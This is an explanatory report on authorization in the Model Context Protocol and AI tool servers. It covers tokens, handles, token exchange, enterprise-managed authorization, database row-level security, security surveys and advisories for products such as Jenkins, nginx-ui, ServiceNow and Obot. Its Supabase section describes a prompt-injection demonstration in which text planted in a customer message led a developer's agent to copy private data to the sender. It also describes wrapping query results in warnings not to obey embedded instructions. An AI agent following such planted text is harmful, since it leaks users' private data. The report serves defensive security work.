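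Each list now comes with a cache lifetime and a label that controls whether shared intermediaries, such as a company's proxy, may store it. A list tailored to Chloe needs the label "private", or an intermediary might serve it to Ben. With the five-minute lifetime in the specification's sample list, Chloe's client could keep showing her the deletion tool for up to five minutes after an administrator took away her right to use it. Neither case lets anyone use a tool without permission if the server checks permissions when the call arrives.

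Because the protocol no longer has sessions, servers that need to remember something between calls use handles, which the language model passes back as ordinary arguments. The design advice for tools describes a handle on an authenticated server as "a name, not a capability", and tells developers to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use it.

Suppose the tracker has a tool that gathers tickets into a batch for editing. Chloe creates a batch that includes ticket 52, the payroll ticket, and receives a handle. Because the handle passes through the language model, it could easily end up in a summary that she shares with Ana. If the server treats the handle as sufficient permission to open the batch, Ana can use it to read ticket 52.

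The security guidance recommends tying a handle to its user by storing the data behind it under both the user's ID and the handle. It also recommends taking the ID from the verified token rather than from anything the client supplies. When Ana presents Chloe's handle, the server looks for a batch stored under Ana's ID and that handle, and finds none. This prevents Ana from using the handle, but it is not a complete permission check. If Chloe loses access to ticket 52 after creating the batch, the server will still find the batch under her ID, so it has to check her permission for each ticket again before it shows or changes anything.

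A server without authentication has no user ID to store. Anyone who has a handle can use it, so the advice for such servers is to make handles hard to guess and let them expire.

### What the protocol leaves to the project

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol, so the rules about tokens apply only if a project adopts them. Local stdio servers take their credentials from the environment and should not follow those rules. A tool server can therefore conform to the protocol without identifying anyone.

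The specification requires every server with tools to "implement proper access controls". It lists this requirement alongside validating inputs, limiting the rate of calls and sanitizing outputs, but does not define "proper". It also does not define any scopes for applications to use. The names `files:read` and `files:write` are examples, and each project decides whether `files:write` covers every file or only the user's own.

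The protocol does not connect these scopes to an application's existing roles. The tracker's developers must decide which scope each tool needs and separately apply the policy on what Ana, Ben and Chloe may do. A call should succeed only if it falls within both the token's scopes and H(u).

The protocol has a standard reply for a call that exceeds the token's scopes, but the project must check H(u) itself, and scopes are usually too coarse to replace that check. Ana's token may carry `tickets:read`, which covers reading tickets in general, but the policy lets her read ticket 17 and not ticket 52. The specification lets a server determine the required scopes from a call's arguments, so the developers could define a separate scope for payroll tickets. But they would be copying the tracker's permissions into the authorization server and would have to update both whenever a permission changed.

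Another reason to consult the tracker's own records is that a token keeps its scopes until it expires, even if the user changes jobs. Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens, which limits the delay before a role change takes effect but doesn't remove it. If the server looks up Chloe's current role at each call, the change takes effect at once.

The July 2026 version also makes it easier to check calls before they reach the tool server. Clients must now copy the tool's name into an HTTP header, which a gateway (a program that sits in front of one or more servers) can read without opening the message. A tool's definition can also mark arguments for copying, such as a ticket number. A gateway that knows the users' roles could then block `delete_ticket` for Ben, but it would also need access to the tracker's permissions to decide whether Ana may read ticket 52. Servers must confirm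 that the header and the message agree, because otherwise a gateway could approve one operation while the server carried out another.

Some of the protocol's other protections serve a different purpose from permission checks. Applications should let a person refuse a tool call, and clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. This helps Chloe catch an agent that is about to delete the wrong ticket, but it doesn't stop Ben, who will confirm a deletion he wants. Per-client consent determines which applications may act for Ana. Tool annotations, such as a "read-only" label, describe tools, and clients must not trust them unless they trust the server.

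*Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance published by the US National Security Agency (NSA) in May 2026, criticizes the protocol's lack of role-based permissions. According to the agency, many implementations have no authentication, and those that have it often fail to distinguish between permission to create, read, update and delete. The tracker has this second problem with Ana and Ben. The document gives no figures for "many" or "often", so it is better evidence that these failures occur than of how common they are.

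The NSA also objected that MCP "currently lacks support for exchanging Role Based Access Control (RBAC) permissions at instantiation", meaning when a client and server set up their connection. RBAC gives permissions to roles, such as "editor", and assigns people to those roles. The NSA was writing about the November 2025 version, which used a handshake to set up the connection. The July 2026 version removed the handshake without adding another place to exchange roles, so the objection still holds in substance.

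It is less clear that such an exchange would close the gap. If Ben's client claimed that he was an administrator, the tool server could not rely on that claim. It would need to get his role from a trusted source, such as the tracker's own database or a token signed by the authorization server. A standard format for roles could make that easier and help outsiders verify what a server enforces, but the server would still have to apply the roles to each ticket. Either way, the NSA's logging advice is useful. The agency recommends recording the identities involved in each tool call, along with authorization failures and violations of role-based rules. With those records, the tracker's developers could notice that a service account was deleting tickets at Ben's request.

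### How the rules developed

The first version of the protocol, from November 2024, had no authorization framework and left authorization to developers (Dhamsania, 2026, *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*). Four later versions added most of the rules described above.

The March 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol introduced its first authorization framework, based on OAuth 2.1, according to the protocol's *Key Changes* for that release. The framework gave remote servers and clients a common way to sign users in. Previously, each developer had to invent their own.

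The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol addressed the problem of tokens ending up at the wrong server. Its change list classifies tool servers as OAuth resource servers and has them publish metadata that directs clients to the right authorization server. It also requires clients to name the server they want a token for, so that malicious servers can't obtain tokens they could use elsewhere. The same release added a separate page of security guidance.

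The November 2025 version made it easier for clients to request fewer permissions at the start. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) lists incremental consent, in which a server's reply specifies the additional scopes a client needs. The release also let clients identify themselves through a published document instead of registering separately with every authorization server that supports the method. It added a second standard way to discover an authorization server's details.

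The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* for July 2026 covers the removal of sessions, the new rule for tool lists and the check on who issued a code. Clients must also keep each authorization server's credentials separate, and register again if a tool server switches to a new authorization server. The release also deprecated dynamic registration.

Most of the four revisions dealt with proving who is calling, so Dhamsania's conclusion that MCP never standardized "how you prove who's calling" is too harsh for remote servers that adopt the authorization rules. Dhamsania's conclusion that it never standardized "what they're allowed to touch" is fair, because scopes limit what a client may request, but no version specifies how a server should apply an application's own permissions.

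Dhamsania also warns that servers from the protocol's first year probably rest on assumptions since dropped from the specification. He offers no survey of servers, but the dates make the concern reasonable. For instance, the March 2025 version did not yet require clients to name the server a token is intended for. Developers who inherit a tool server should find out which version it follows before relying on any of these protections.

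The next changes will probably concern agents that work without a person present. *The New MCP Roadmap*, by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), describes today's authorization as "built around a person approving access in a browser". An optional extension already lets a company manage access centrally (Carleton, 2026, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*). The maintainers write that more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud for an absent user or pass narrower authority to sub-agents. They want to replace pasted keys and long-lived tokens with a standard way for servers to recognize such agents. They also plan to finish work on tokens tied to a cryptographic key, so that a thief could not use a stolen token without the key.

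Passing narrower authority to sub-agents would bring the protocol closer to Gallo's rule that permissions can only shrink along a chain of calls. But the roadmap is not a commitment, and it does not list a way to map scopes to an application's own roles.

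## Whose credentials a tool call uses

A tool server is not allowed to forward the token it receives, so it needs a second credential to call another service. The Model Context Protocol does not specify whose permissions that credential carries. Developers have four main options, which differ in how much information about the person making the request reaches the other service.

The comparison below assumes that the tracker service checks the permissions of whoever the credential identifies and that the tool server does no checks of its own. The audit log is the tracker service's record of who did what.

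| Credential | Caller, as the tracker service knows it | Name in the audit log | When a permission gap can open |
|---|---|---|---|
| One service account for all users | The tool server | The tool server | When the account may do something the user may not |
| A personal token in the server's settings | The token's owner | The owner | When anyone else can use the server |
| A token for one user and one service | The user | The user | When the server attaches the wrong user's token |
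| An agent identity that names the user | The agent, acting for the user | Both | When the service checks only the agent's permissions |

### Service accounts and personal tokens

If the tool server uses a service account, the tracker's log shows the tool server deleting ticket 17, whether Ben or Chloe asked for it. The same thing happens when a company gives all its employees one token. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) warns that every action then appears under a single identity, so investigators can't trace an incident to a person. One compromised computer also exposes the whole company's token, and replacing it means updating every employee's settings.

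If the tool server authenticates its users, it can keep its own log, though an investigator would have to match its entries with the tracker's. The tool server could also close the gap by checking H(u) before using the service account, but the developers would then have to maintain the policy in two places. A service account is a better fit for work that no particular user directs, such as a nightly count of open tickets.

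Ben could instead run the tool server on his laptop with his personal token in its settings, which would limit the server to his permissions. The log would show Ben's name, but it might not show whether he, his script or his agent made the request.

This works only as long as nobody else can use Ben's server. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "caller identity confusion" for servers that obtain authorization once and then let other callers use it. The paper describes servers that check nothing, servers that check once and reuse the result for everyone, and a smaller number that tie the authorization to each caller. Only the last kind keeps callers apart. The service behind the tool server can't correct the mistake, because it receives the same credential whoever is calling.

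The tracker's developers could make this mistake by moving a working server from Chloe's laptop to a shared machine and leaving her token in the settings. Ana and Ben could then do anything Chloe is allowed to do. The gap would be the same as with an all-powerful service account, but the log would be more misleading, because it would show Chloe making deletions she knew nothing about.

### Exchanging one token for another

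A tool server for the whole company can obtain a separate token for each user. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way to do this, also known as RFC 8693. When Ben asks his agent to edit ticket 17, the exchange works as follows:

1. Ben's client sends the tool server a token that is valid only for the tool server.
2. The tool server sends this token to the authorization server as the `subject_token`, which represents the person the request is for. It also names the tracker service as the place where it wants to use the new token.
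3. The authorization server validates Ben's token, applies its own policy and issues a new token for the tracker service. The new token can have narrower scopes than the old one.
4. The tool server calls the tracker service with the new token.

The tool server should prove its own identity in step 2. The standard allows authorization servers to skip this check, but Jones and colleagues warn that anyone with a stolen token could then exchange it for other tokens.

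The tool server can also send an `actor_token`, which identifies the program that will use the new token. The authorization server can then issue a token that names both parties. Adapted to the tracker, the standard's example of such a token looks like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "company-login",
  "aud": "tracker-service",
  "exp": 1796428860,
  "scope": "tickets:read tickets:edit",
  "sub": "ben",
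  "act": { "sub": "tracker-tool-server" }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the service that may accept the token and the time it expires. The subject, `sub`, is Ben, and the actor, `act`, is the tool server working for him. The authorization server signs the token, so the tool server can't replace Ben's name with Chloe's.

Without the `act` line, the tracker service could not tell the tool server from Ben. Jones and colleagues call this "impersonation", even though the authorization server has approved it and can limit its scope and duration. They use "delegation" only for tokens in which the actor keeps a separate identity. Many people call both kinds "delegated tokens", so a developer who reads that a product supports delegation should check whether its tokens name the actor.

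Impersonation is enough to apply Ben's permissions, but the tool server still has to attach the right token to each call. A server that mixed up the tokens it stores for many users would recreate the caller confusion that Huang and colleagues describe. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the two tokens, so the new one may keep working after someone revokes the old one. In the standard's main example, the new token lasts one minute, which keeps this risk small.

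When the service behind the tool server belongs to another company, the tool server can ask the user to approve access there through OAuth. The tool server then gets a token for each user. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that 81 of the 119 servers it tested in depth acted as OAuth clients of an outside service.

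### Naming both the agent and the user

If the token names both the tool server and Ben, the tracker's log can record that the server edited the ticket for Ben. When each agent has its own identity, the company can also tell Ben's edits from his agent's and revoke the agent's access without locking Ben out.

Whether this prevents a permission gap depends on how the service uses the two names. Let A be the set of action-and-resource pairs that the agent's own account may perform, and suppose that for ticket 17 it contains reading, editing and deleting. If the service requires both parties to have permission, Ben's agent can perform

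H(Ben) ∩ A = {(read, 17), (edit, 17)}.

If the service checks only A and copies Ben's name into the log, the agent can also delete the ticket. This leaves the same gap as a service account, although the log shows whom the agent was working for. Jones and colleagues specify which names a service may consider when it decides on access, but they let the service decide how to combine them.

Tokens can also record longer chains. If an AI assistant calls the tool server and the tool server calls a search service, one `act` entry can contain another, with the current actor in the outermost entry. Under the standard, services must not use the earlier actors in access decisions, so their entries are only a history and don't enforce Gallo's rule that permissions can only shrink along a chain.

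Support for this arrangement is still patchy. In the April draft *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing standards supply useful parts but no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different types of token. A company that combines products from several vendors therefore can't assume that they all interpret `act` the same way.

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

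Token exchange can supply the credential that a tool server uses to access the service behind it. MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension covers the earlier step, in which the AI application gets a token for the tool server. Carleton announced in June 2026 that the extension was stable.

Under the protocol's ordinary rules, each employee approves each tool server separately. The Model Context Protocol announcement says that this leaves security teams without a consistent policy or a central record, and that employees can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The extension moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the system employees use to sign in to work applications. Okta was the first identity provider to support the extension, and the first tool servers to do so included Atlassian's and Supabase's.

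When Ana uses the tracker through her AI assistant, the process has five steps:

1. Ana signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, and the assistant receives a signed statement of who she is.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider to exchange this statement for an ID-JAG, a short-lived signed grant addressed to the tracker's authorization server.
3. The identity provider applies the administrator's policy. If the policy allows the request, it issues the ID-JAG.
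4. The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the tracker's authorization server, which checks it and issues an access token.
5. The assistant calls the tool server with the access token.

Ana doesn't see an approval page for the tracker because the identity provider has already decided whether this assistant may act for her there, and with which scopes. The decision can depend on her groups, her role and conditions the administrator sets.

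The tracker's side makes a separate decision. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, the draft standard on which the extension rests, let the application's authorization server refuse an ID-JAG or grant fewer scopes than it lists. Before it issues a token, that server has to establish several things:

- **A trusted provider issued the ID-JAG.** Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* tells developers to keep a list of trusted providers for each customer, and to reject any other provider even if its signature is valid. Otherwise one customer's provider might be able to vouch for another customer's employees.
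- **The ID-JAG is for this exchange.** It must be unexpired, name this authorization server as its audience, and name the client that presents it.
- **The person matches the right account.** The extension's documentation recommends the provider's stable user identifier, with the email address as a fallback for older accounts. The fallback needs care, since a new employee who inherits a former colleague's address could also inherit the account.

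Even after these checks, the application still has to decide what Ana may do with each ticket. The identity provider may have a record that she is allowed to use the tracker, but it probably has no record that ticket 52 is about payroll. The extension's documentation therefore tells the application's developers to map the ID-JAG's contents to permissions themselves. The extension also doesn't control which credential the tool server uses next. A server could accept only properly issued tokens from Ana and then fetch ticket 52 for her with a service account.

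When an administrator revokes an employee's access at the identity provider, clients can no longer obtain new ID-JAGs for that employee, but an access token the tracker has already issued will work until it expires unless the tracker cancels it. The documentation is therefore only partly right that revocation takes effect immediately in every client. In one example by Parecki and colleagues, the ID-JAG lasts five minutes and the access token lasts a day. Developers can choose a much shorter life for the access token with little inconvenience to users. Anthropic notes that a one-hour token doesn't force people to sign in every hour, because Claude can obtain a new ID-JAG in the background.

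The extension can't help with a tool server that has no authentication, because such a server never requests a token. The draft standard also recommends the method only for clients that can keep a secret, and says others should send the user to an ordinary approval page. It doesn't define how an ID-JAG should name an agent separately from its user. Parecki and colleagues warn that extending the draft carelessly could let a client pair a valid user's token with an unrelated agent's token, and so overstate what the agent may do.

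### Databases and row-level security

The choice of credential matters even more when a tool server connects directly to a database, because it then skips the permission checks in the application. Some databases can make checks of their own through row-level security. An administrator attaches rules to a table, and the database uses them to decide which rows each account may read or change. In the tracker, one rule could make payroll tickets visible only to Chloe. A tool that asks for all tickets would then get different results depending on how it connects:

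| Account used for the query | Result when Ana asks | Result when Chloe asks |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own | 17 | 17 and 52 |
| A shared account that may not read payroll tickets | 17 | 17 |
| An administrative account exempt from the rules | 17 and 52 | 17 and 52 |

Reading through the shared account is safe here, but it hides ticket 52 from Chloe, who is allowed to see it. The administrative account shows Ana a ticket that the policy denies her, even though it still works correctly for everyone who connects as themselves.

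To apply the rule to Ana, the database must be able to identify her as the user behind the query. According to *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a tool server typically signs in to the database once and sends every later query under the same account. Some databases let a program in the middle pass along the user's identity, but only if that program's developers build this in.

Supabase, which provides databases to app developers, faced public criticism over this issue in mid-2025, after researchers at General Analysis demonstrated it on a project with row-level security switched on. In their demonstration, a developer's AI agent read messages from customers, and text planted in one message led the agent to copy private data to a place where the sender could read it. Willison (2025) pointed out in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* that the agent connected through an account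 called `service_role`, which bypasses all row-level security. According to the security company Pomerium, Supabase's documentation says that its service keys bypass this security by design.

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) responded that no customer had reported a leak through MCP, and that the risk exists wherever a language model can query private data. The company also said that MCP does not bypass row-level security and that this security remained "fully enforced", but acknowledged that the server in the demonstration had operated at a higher privilege. These statements are compatible with Willison's because the database enforced its rules on every account they covered, and they did not cover `service_role`.

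The developer in the scenario was probably entitled to read the whole database, so the problem was that the agent followed a stranger's text, not that the developer's permissions were wrong. Even so, the credential determined how much data the agent could reach. If the agent had read the messages through an account limited to support data, it could not have read the private table.

Supabase had earlier wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to obey instructions inside them, and had experimented with classifiers to detect dangerous content. It acknowledged that these measures reduced the risk without eliminating it. It also offered a read-only mode, but still considered prompt injection the main danger there. Its central advice was never to connect agents to production data, meaning the live data of real users. This is sound, but Supabase noted in the same post that many people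 who build apps with AI have no separate test database, so they will find the advice hard to follow.

Supabase's planned improvements included a tool server that would use a project's existing permissions and row-level rules, and access tokens limited to particular tools and data. By December 2025 the company's server was hosted and used OAuth, according to Glama's *Postgres MCP Server Review* (2025). Signing in through OAuth identifies the developer, but it does not by itself make the database apply the rules for one of the app's users.

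Ma and colleagues propose a control outside the tool server. Their system, MAP, sets a maximum access level for each server process (read-only, write or administrative). The host computer inspects each outgoing query and blocks any that exceeds this level, even if the database account would allow it. In their test, MAP blocked an attempt to delete a table by a server meant only to read data. MAP added 28 microseconds to the average query and reduced median throughput by 13.6%.

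MAP distinguishes between processes, not people. If Ana and Ben share a server with a write ceiling, MAP lets both edit. A read-only ceiling would stop Ana from editing but not from reading ticket 52. MAP limits the damage an overpowered account can do, but the company still needs row-level rules or checks in the application to separate its users.

### What surveys have measured

Several surveys show how tool servers hold credentials and whether they authenticate callers. Besides the studies by Ma, Huang and Zhou and their colleagues, these include Skverer's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (2025), written for the security company Astrix; Bloomberry's count of company-run servers (2026); and the live tests in *Exposed by Design* (2026). None of these studies measures the permission gap.

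| Study and date | Sample | Method | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, November 2026 | 254 servers for SQL databases | Compared privileges in setup instructions with operations in the code | 81.5% asked for more than the code used |
| *Exposed by Design*, August 2026 | 414 internet-facing servers | Tested live servers | 91.8% lacked OAuth |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live remote servers | Found candidates with search engines, then contacted each one | 40.55% had no authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, 29% used a fixed token or key |
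| Huang and colleagues, March 2026 | 6,137 servers | Analyzed code, with some live tests | 46.4% had missing, stored or reused authorization |
| Bloomberry, February 2026 | 1,412 company-run servers | Tracked servers open to outside users | 38.7% required no authentication |
| Skverer, October 2025 | Over 5,200 open-source servers | Analyzed how the servers manage credentials | 53% relied on long-lived keys or tokens, 8.5% used OAuth |

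The result from Ma and colleagues comes closest to the permission gap, because a confused deputy can misuse privileges it doesn't need. Of the 254 servers, 47 explicitly requested full control of the database, and 31 of those contained only operations that read or add data. Ma and colleagues also found database credentials written into the files of 46 servers. But the study compares a server's privileges with its code, not with its users' permissions. A server that requests only the read access it needs would pass, even if it showed Ana ticket 52. The comparison may also overstate the excess for some servers, because it leaves out queries that exist only while the server is running.

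The 46.4% that Huang and colleagues report also needs careful interpretation, because reusing authorization is dangerous when several people or programs can reach a server but may be harmless on a laptop with one user. NHI Mgmt Group's summary of the Astrix study lists as a weakness that 79% of servers receive keys through environment variables. But local servers are supposed to get their credentials from the environment under the Model Context Protocol, so this figure is weak evidence of whose permissions they use.

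The two estimates of servers without authentication are close, at 40.55% and 38.7%. The 91.8% in *Exposed by Design* also includes servers that use fixed tokens or keys. The comparable figure from Zhou and colleagues is 69.55%, and the remaining difference probably reflects which servers each study covered. *Exposed by Design* found that fixed tokens often offered little protection because they were predictable or empty. It also counted 687 tools that advertised the ability to run system commands and required no authentication.

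A server without authentication does not always have a permission gap. If a tool searches public documentation, everyone is already allowed to read what it returns. When Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of unauthenticated servers, most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had left open by mistake. It held more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses, and everyone outside the company had a permission gap for all of them.

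OAuth does not guarantee security either. All 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested in depth had at least one flaw in how they authenticated clients or handled approval. The researchers tested only servers that supported dynamic registration and that they could test from outside, so the sample may not represent OAuth servers in general.

To measure the permission gap, researchers would need each application's permission policy and accounts with different roles, and they would have to try the same actions from each account through the tool server. An application's own developers already have this access, which internet scans lack, so they are better placed to run the test than outside researchers.

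## Cases where the agent interface allowed more than the human one

Security advisories, unlike the surveys, describe individual permission gaps. An advisory is a public notice about a software flaw that usually lists the affected versions and the fix. Most of these flaws have a CVE number, which identifies them in a public catalogue, and a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS).

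Seven products had flaws, made public between June 2025 and May 2026, that let people use an agent-facing interface to gain access the product's policy denied them.

| Product | What the policy required | What was enough on the agent's side | Severity | Fix | Known attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jenkins, which builds and tests software | Build permission, to start a build | Permission to read the job | 5.4 | October 2025 | None |
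| AI Engine, a plugin for WordPress websites | Administrator role, to manage users | Any account on the site | 8.8 | June 2025 | None reported |
| nginx-ui, which manages web servers | A login | Network access to the server | 9.8 | March 2026 | Yes |
| ServiceNow, which handles requests inside companies | The user's own sign-in | The user's email address and a secret common to all customers | 9.3 | October 2025 | None |
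| Obot, a gateway to tool servers | Membership of an approved group | Any account, plus the tool server's ID | 9.6 | May 2026 | None reported |
| Open WebUI, an AI chat platform | Permission to use the tool | Any account, plus the tool's ID | 7.1 | Version 0.8.6 | Demonstration only |
| Asana, which tracks projects | Membership of the organization | Use of the tool server from another organization | No score | June 2025 | None known |

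ServiceNow's score uses a newer version of CVSS than the others, so it is not strictly comparable with them.

### Missing checks on actions

Jenkins administrators can let a user read a job, which is a saved set of build instructions, without letting that user start it. In October 2025, the project disclosed that three tools in a plugin that adds a tool server to Jenkins did not check permissions. According to Jenkins (2025), the `triggerBuild` tool let anyone who could read a job start it. The `getJobScm` tool showed where a job gets its source code, even to users without Extended Read, the permission that controls access to a job's configuration. The `getStatus` tool gave the names of the installation's configured clouds to users without even general read access.

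If Ana may read a job but not start it in the human interface, the agent interface still allows the start, so (start, job) is in G(Ana) but not in H(Ana). This can matter because many companies use builds to release software as well as to test it.

*CVE-2025-64132*, an analysis of the flaw by the security company Miggo, describes how the developers fixed it by adding a check for the Build permission inside `triggerBuild` and similar checks in the other two tools. The plugin runs inside Jenkins and can call Jenkins's internal functions directly. Those functions evidently did not check the Build permission themselves, or the new check in `triggerBuild` would have been unnecessary. A tool server built into the main service therefore does not necessarily share the service's permission checks. Its tools can still bypass them by calling internal functions, much as a library does when it opens the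 database directly.

*CVE-2025-64132* (2025), an entry in the software company GitLab's advisory database, rates the flaw as medium severity, with a score of 5.4. An engineer at CloudBees, which sells products based on Jenkins, found it. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-64132* lists the flaw's exploitation status as "none", based on an assessment by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.

Eight months later, Jenkins (2026) disclosed a fourth tool with the same problem. The `getReplayScripts` tool let anyone who could read a job see the script that defines a build's steps. The repaired version requires Extended Read, the permission that `getJobScm` had failed to check. *CVE-2026-57300* (2026), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores this flaw at 4.3. Repairing tools one at a time does not protect tools that the developers overlook or add later.

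The AI Engine plugin had a wider gap, because one faulty check covered all its tools. The plugin lets AI agents run a WordPress site, including its posts, settings and user accounts. Wordfence's *100,000 WordPress Sites Affected by Privilege Escalation via MCP in AI Engine* (2025) reports that the plugin checked only whether a user was logged in. Many sites let visitors register as "subscribers", who have almost no rights. Subscribers could use the tools to edit or delete other people's posts, or to make themselves administrators.

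That last action changes the policy's own records. Once a subscriber has become an administrator, H(u) includes everything an administrator may do, so comparing the two interfaces shows no gap for that person. A developer who suspects that someone has used such a flaw should therefore check past role changes as well as current permissions.

Setting an access token for the tool server did not fix the flaw, because the plugin still fell back on accepting logged-in users. But the tool server was off by default, and a site owner had to enable two settings to expose it, so the number of exposed sites was probably well below the 100,000 that had the plugin installed. Wordfence, which makes security software for WordPress, reported the flaw on May 21, 2025, and the developer released the fixed version on June 18.

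The repaired version admits only administrators by default. The rule is coarse because an editor who may change posts on the web pages cannot do so through an agent, but it is still consistent in the sense used for the tracker. It also saves the developer from writing a separate check for each tool, though only by preventing most of the site's users from using agents.

Later versions were vulnerable despite the new check. In May 2026, Wordfence's *AI Engine 3.4.9* (2026) described a version that accepted any valid OAuth token without checking whether its owner was an administrator. A subscriber could again use the administrators' tools, and the score was again 8.8. Wordfence's record also lists an October 2026 flaw in how AI applications register with the plugin, which let people without an account take over an administrator's account. All three flaws led to the same tools through different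 ways of signing in or connecting.

### Missing and weak authentication

nginx-ui gives administrators a web page for managing the nginx web server. Its tool server did not verify that the caller had an account. A client opens a connection and receives replies on one route, or web address, and sends its tool calls to a second.

According to *CVE-2026-33032 Detail*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, the first route required both a login and a permitted network address, while the second checked only the address. The list of permitted addresses was empty by default, and the software treated an empty list as permission for everyone.

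The policy does not allow a person without an account to do anything, so H(u) is empty and the permission gap is everything the tools can do. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, says the server offered 12 tools. Five only read information. The other seven could make changes, such as restarting nginx or rewriting its configuration, and anyone who can rewrite the configuration controls the websites behind it.

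Pluto Security suggests that developers see the first route as the connection that needs protection and the second as just a channel for data. The protocol's current Streamable HTTP connection uses a single address, which makes this mistake less likely.

Pluto Security's account does not make clear whether an outsider first needed a secret. The company writes that an attack needed no credentials, but its demonstration begins with a session on the protected route, which normally requires the installation's secret. The project's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-33032* (2026), supports the claim that none were needed. It states that "any network attacker" could use every tool without authentication, and the severity score of 9.8 is based on an attacker with no privileges. But the advisory does not discuss the session, so it does not fully resolve the question.

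The sources also disagree about which versions are affected. Pluto Security checked the source code and concluded that 2.3.3 was the last vulnerable version and that 2.3.4, released on March 15, 2026, contained the fix. NVD lists 2.3.5 and earlier. GitLab lists versions up to 1.99 and no fix, and Pluto Security found the same range in the project's advisory. Pluto Security's conclusion is the most convincing because the company identified the change that fixed the code. Administrators did not need to resolve the disagreement, since they could follow the advice of Rapid7 (2026), another security company, and install 2.3.6, the newest version at the time.

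The repair added the missing login check to the second route. The developers also added a regression test, an automated test that fails if an old fault returns. It works as follows:

1. The test empties the list of permitted network addresses. An empty list lets everyone through, so only the login check can cause a refusal.
2. It sets up the server's routes with the same function that the real program uses.
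3. It sends each of the two routes a request without credentials.
4. It passes only if both routes answer with status 403.

The first two steps make this a good test. If the address list had blocked the request, the test would have passed even with the login check missing. If the test had defined its own routes, it would have checked those routes instead of the ones users reach.

Pluto Security notes that the test would have caught the original flaw. However, the test covers only the two routes it lists, so a third would go untested until somebody added it. It also checks only authentication, so the AI Engine plugin would have passed a test like this while still letting a subscriber manage users.

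Attackers have used the nginx-ui flaw. Pluto Security cites the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, which counted it among 31 high-impact flaws that attackers exploited in March 2026. On April 17, the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Nginx UI* (2026) also warned of exploitation. Neither source gives the number of victims. Pluto Security found 2,689 nginx-ui installations reachable from the internet, but did not establish how many ran a vulnerable version.

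ServiceNow's flaw also concerned authentication, but its interface for agents is a chatbot rather than an MCP server. Employees typically sign in through their company's login system, often with a second proof of identity such as a code on their phone. Outside programs can also send messages to ServiceNow's chatbot, Virtual Agent, on an employee's behalf. When ServiceNow extended this arrangement to AI agents, it added connections that required much weaker proof of identity.

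AppOmni, the security company that discovered the flaw, found that these connections used the same fixed secret at every customer and matched a caller to an account by email address alone. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the official record of the flaw, an outsider could impersonate another user and do anything that user was allowed to do.

If an outsider supplied Chloe's email address, ServiceNow would check Chloe's permissions and correctly find that she may delete a ticket. The outsider could then delete it. Adding more permission checks would not help, because each one would check Chloe's permissions instead of the outsider's.

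AppOmni showed how serious this could be with an example AI agent that came with the product and could create any kind of record. Acting as an administrator, AppOmni's researcher had the agent create a new administrator account. As with nginx-ui, only one route required a login. A separate interface for outside agents required a ServiceNow account, but the chatbot's interface gave access to the same agents without one.

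AppOmni reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later. ServiceNow also removed the example agent. CyberScoop reported that ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix. AppOmni recommends requiring a second proof of identity when a connection links a person to an account. It also recommends that companies approve agents before use and remove those they no longer need, which would limit the damage from another impersonation flaw.

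### Restrictions that stopped at the menu

Obot lets a company run many tool servers behind one gateway. Administrators write access rules specifying which groups of employees may use which servers. A rule might allow only two people in human resources to use the personnel records server.

The web interface applied these rules and did not show the server to anyone else. But GitLab's *GHSA-vw82-7fv8-r6gp* (2026) explains that the gateway did not enforce them when a client connected. Any employee with an Obot account who had a server's ID could connect to it and call its tools. The ID was only supposed to name the server, but the gateway in effect treated it as a capability. This is the same fault as hiding a Delete button without blocking the delete request, except that it exposed an entire tool server.

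Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-42888 · Go · Github.Com/Obot-Platform/Obot* (2026) gives a fuller version of the advisory. When a user signed in to connect to a server, Obot correctly worked out whether the access rules allowed it, but a second check, which belonged to the web interface, then wrongly granted access.

The advisory does not explain how Obot combined the two checks, but the result is what one would expect if either check's approval was enough. If one check approves the set of pairs P and another approves Q, requiring both allows P ∩ Q, while accepting either allows P ∪ Q. When either is enough, adding a check can widen access but never narrow it. Developers who add a check for safety should therefore confirm that its refusal stops the request.

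The harm depended on which services the gateway connected to. Obot called the outside service with stored credentials, so an employee with no right to use the personnel server could read and possibly change anything those credentials gave access to. The advisory's examples include tools for updating an employee's record and requesting time off. The flaw scored 9.6, and the project fixed it in version 0.21.1. Neither GitLab nor Positive Technologies mentions any exploitation.

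Open WebUI had a similar fault with individual tools. Organizations run this platform on their own computers to give people a chat page for AI models, and it can restrict some tools to certain users. Programs can also send it chat requests directly, and each request can name the tools the model may use. GitHub Security Lab (2026) found that the platform fetched any tools named in a request without checking whether the user had permission to use them. It then ran those tools with the authentication token stored on the server.

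In Open WebUI, the caller supplied the list of tools that the language model could pick from, so the server needed to check the list against the user's permissions before using it, just as the tracker service has to check the ticket number that Ben sends. A developer may treat such a list as a limit on what can happen, because in most tool calls the server prepares it.

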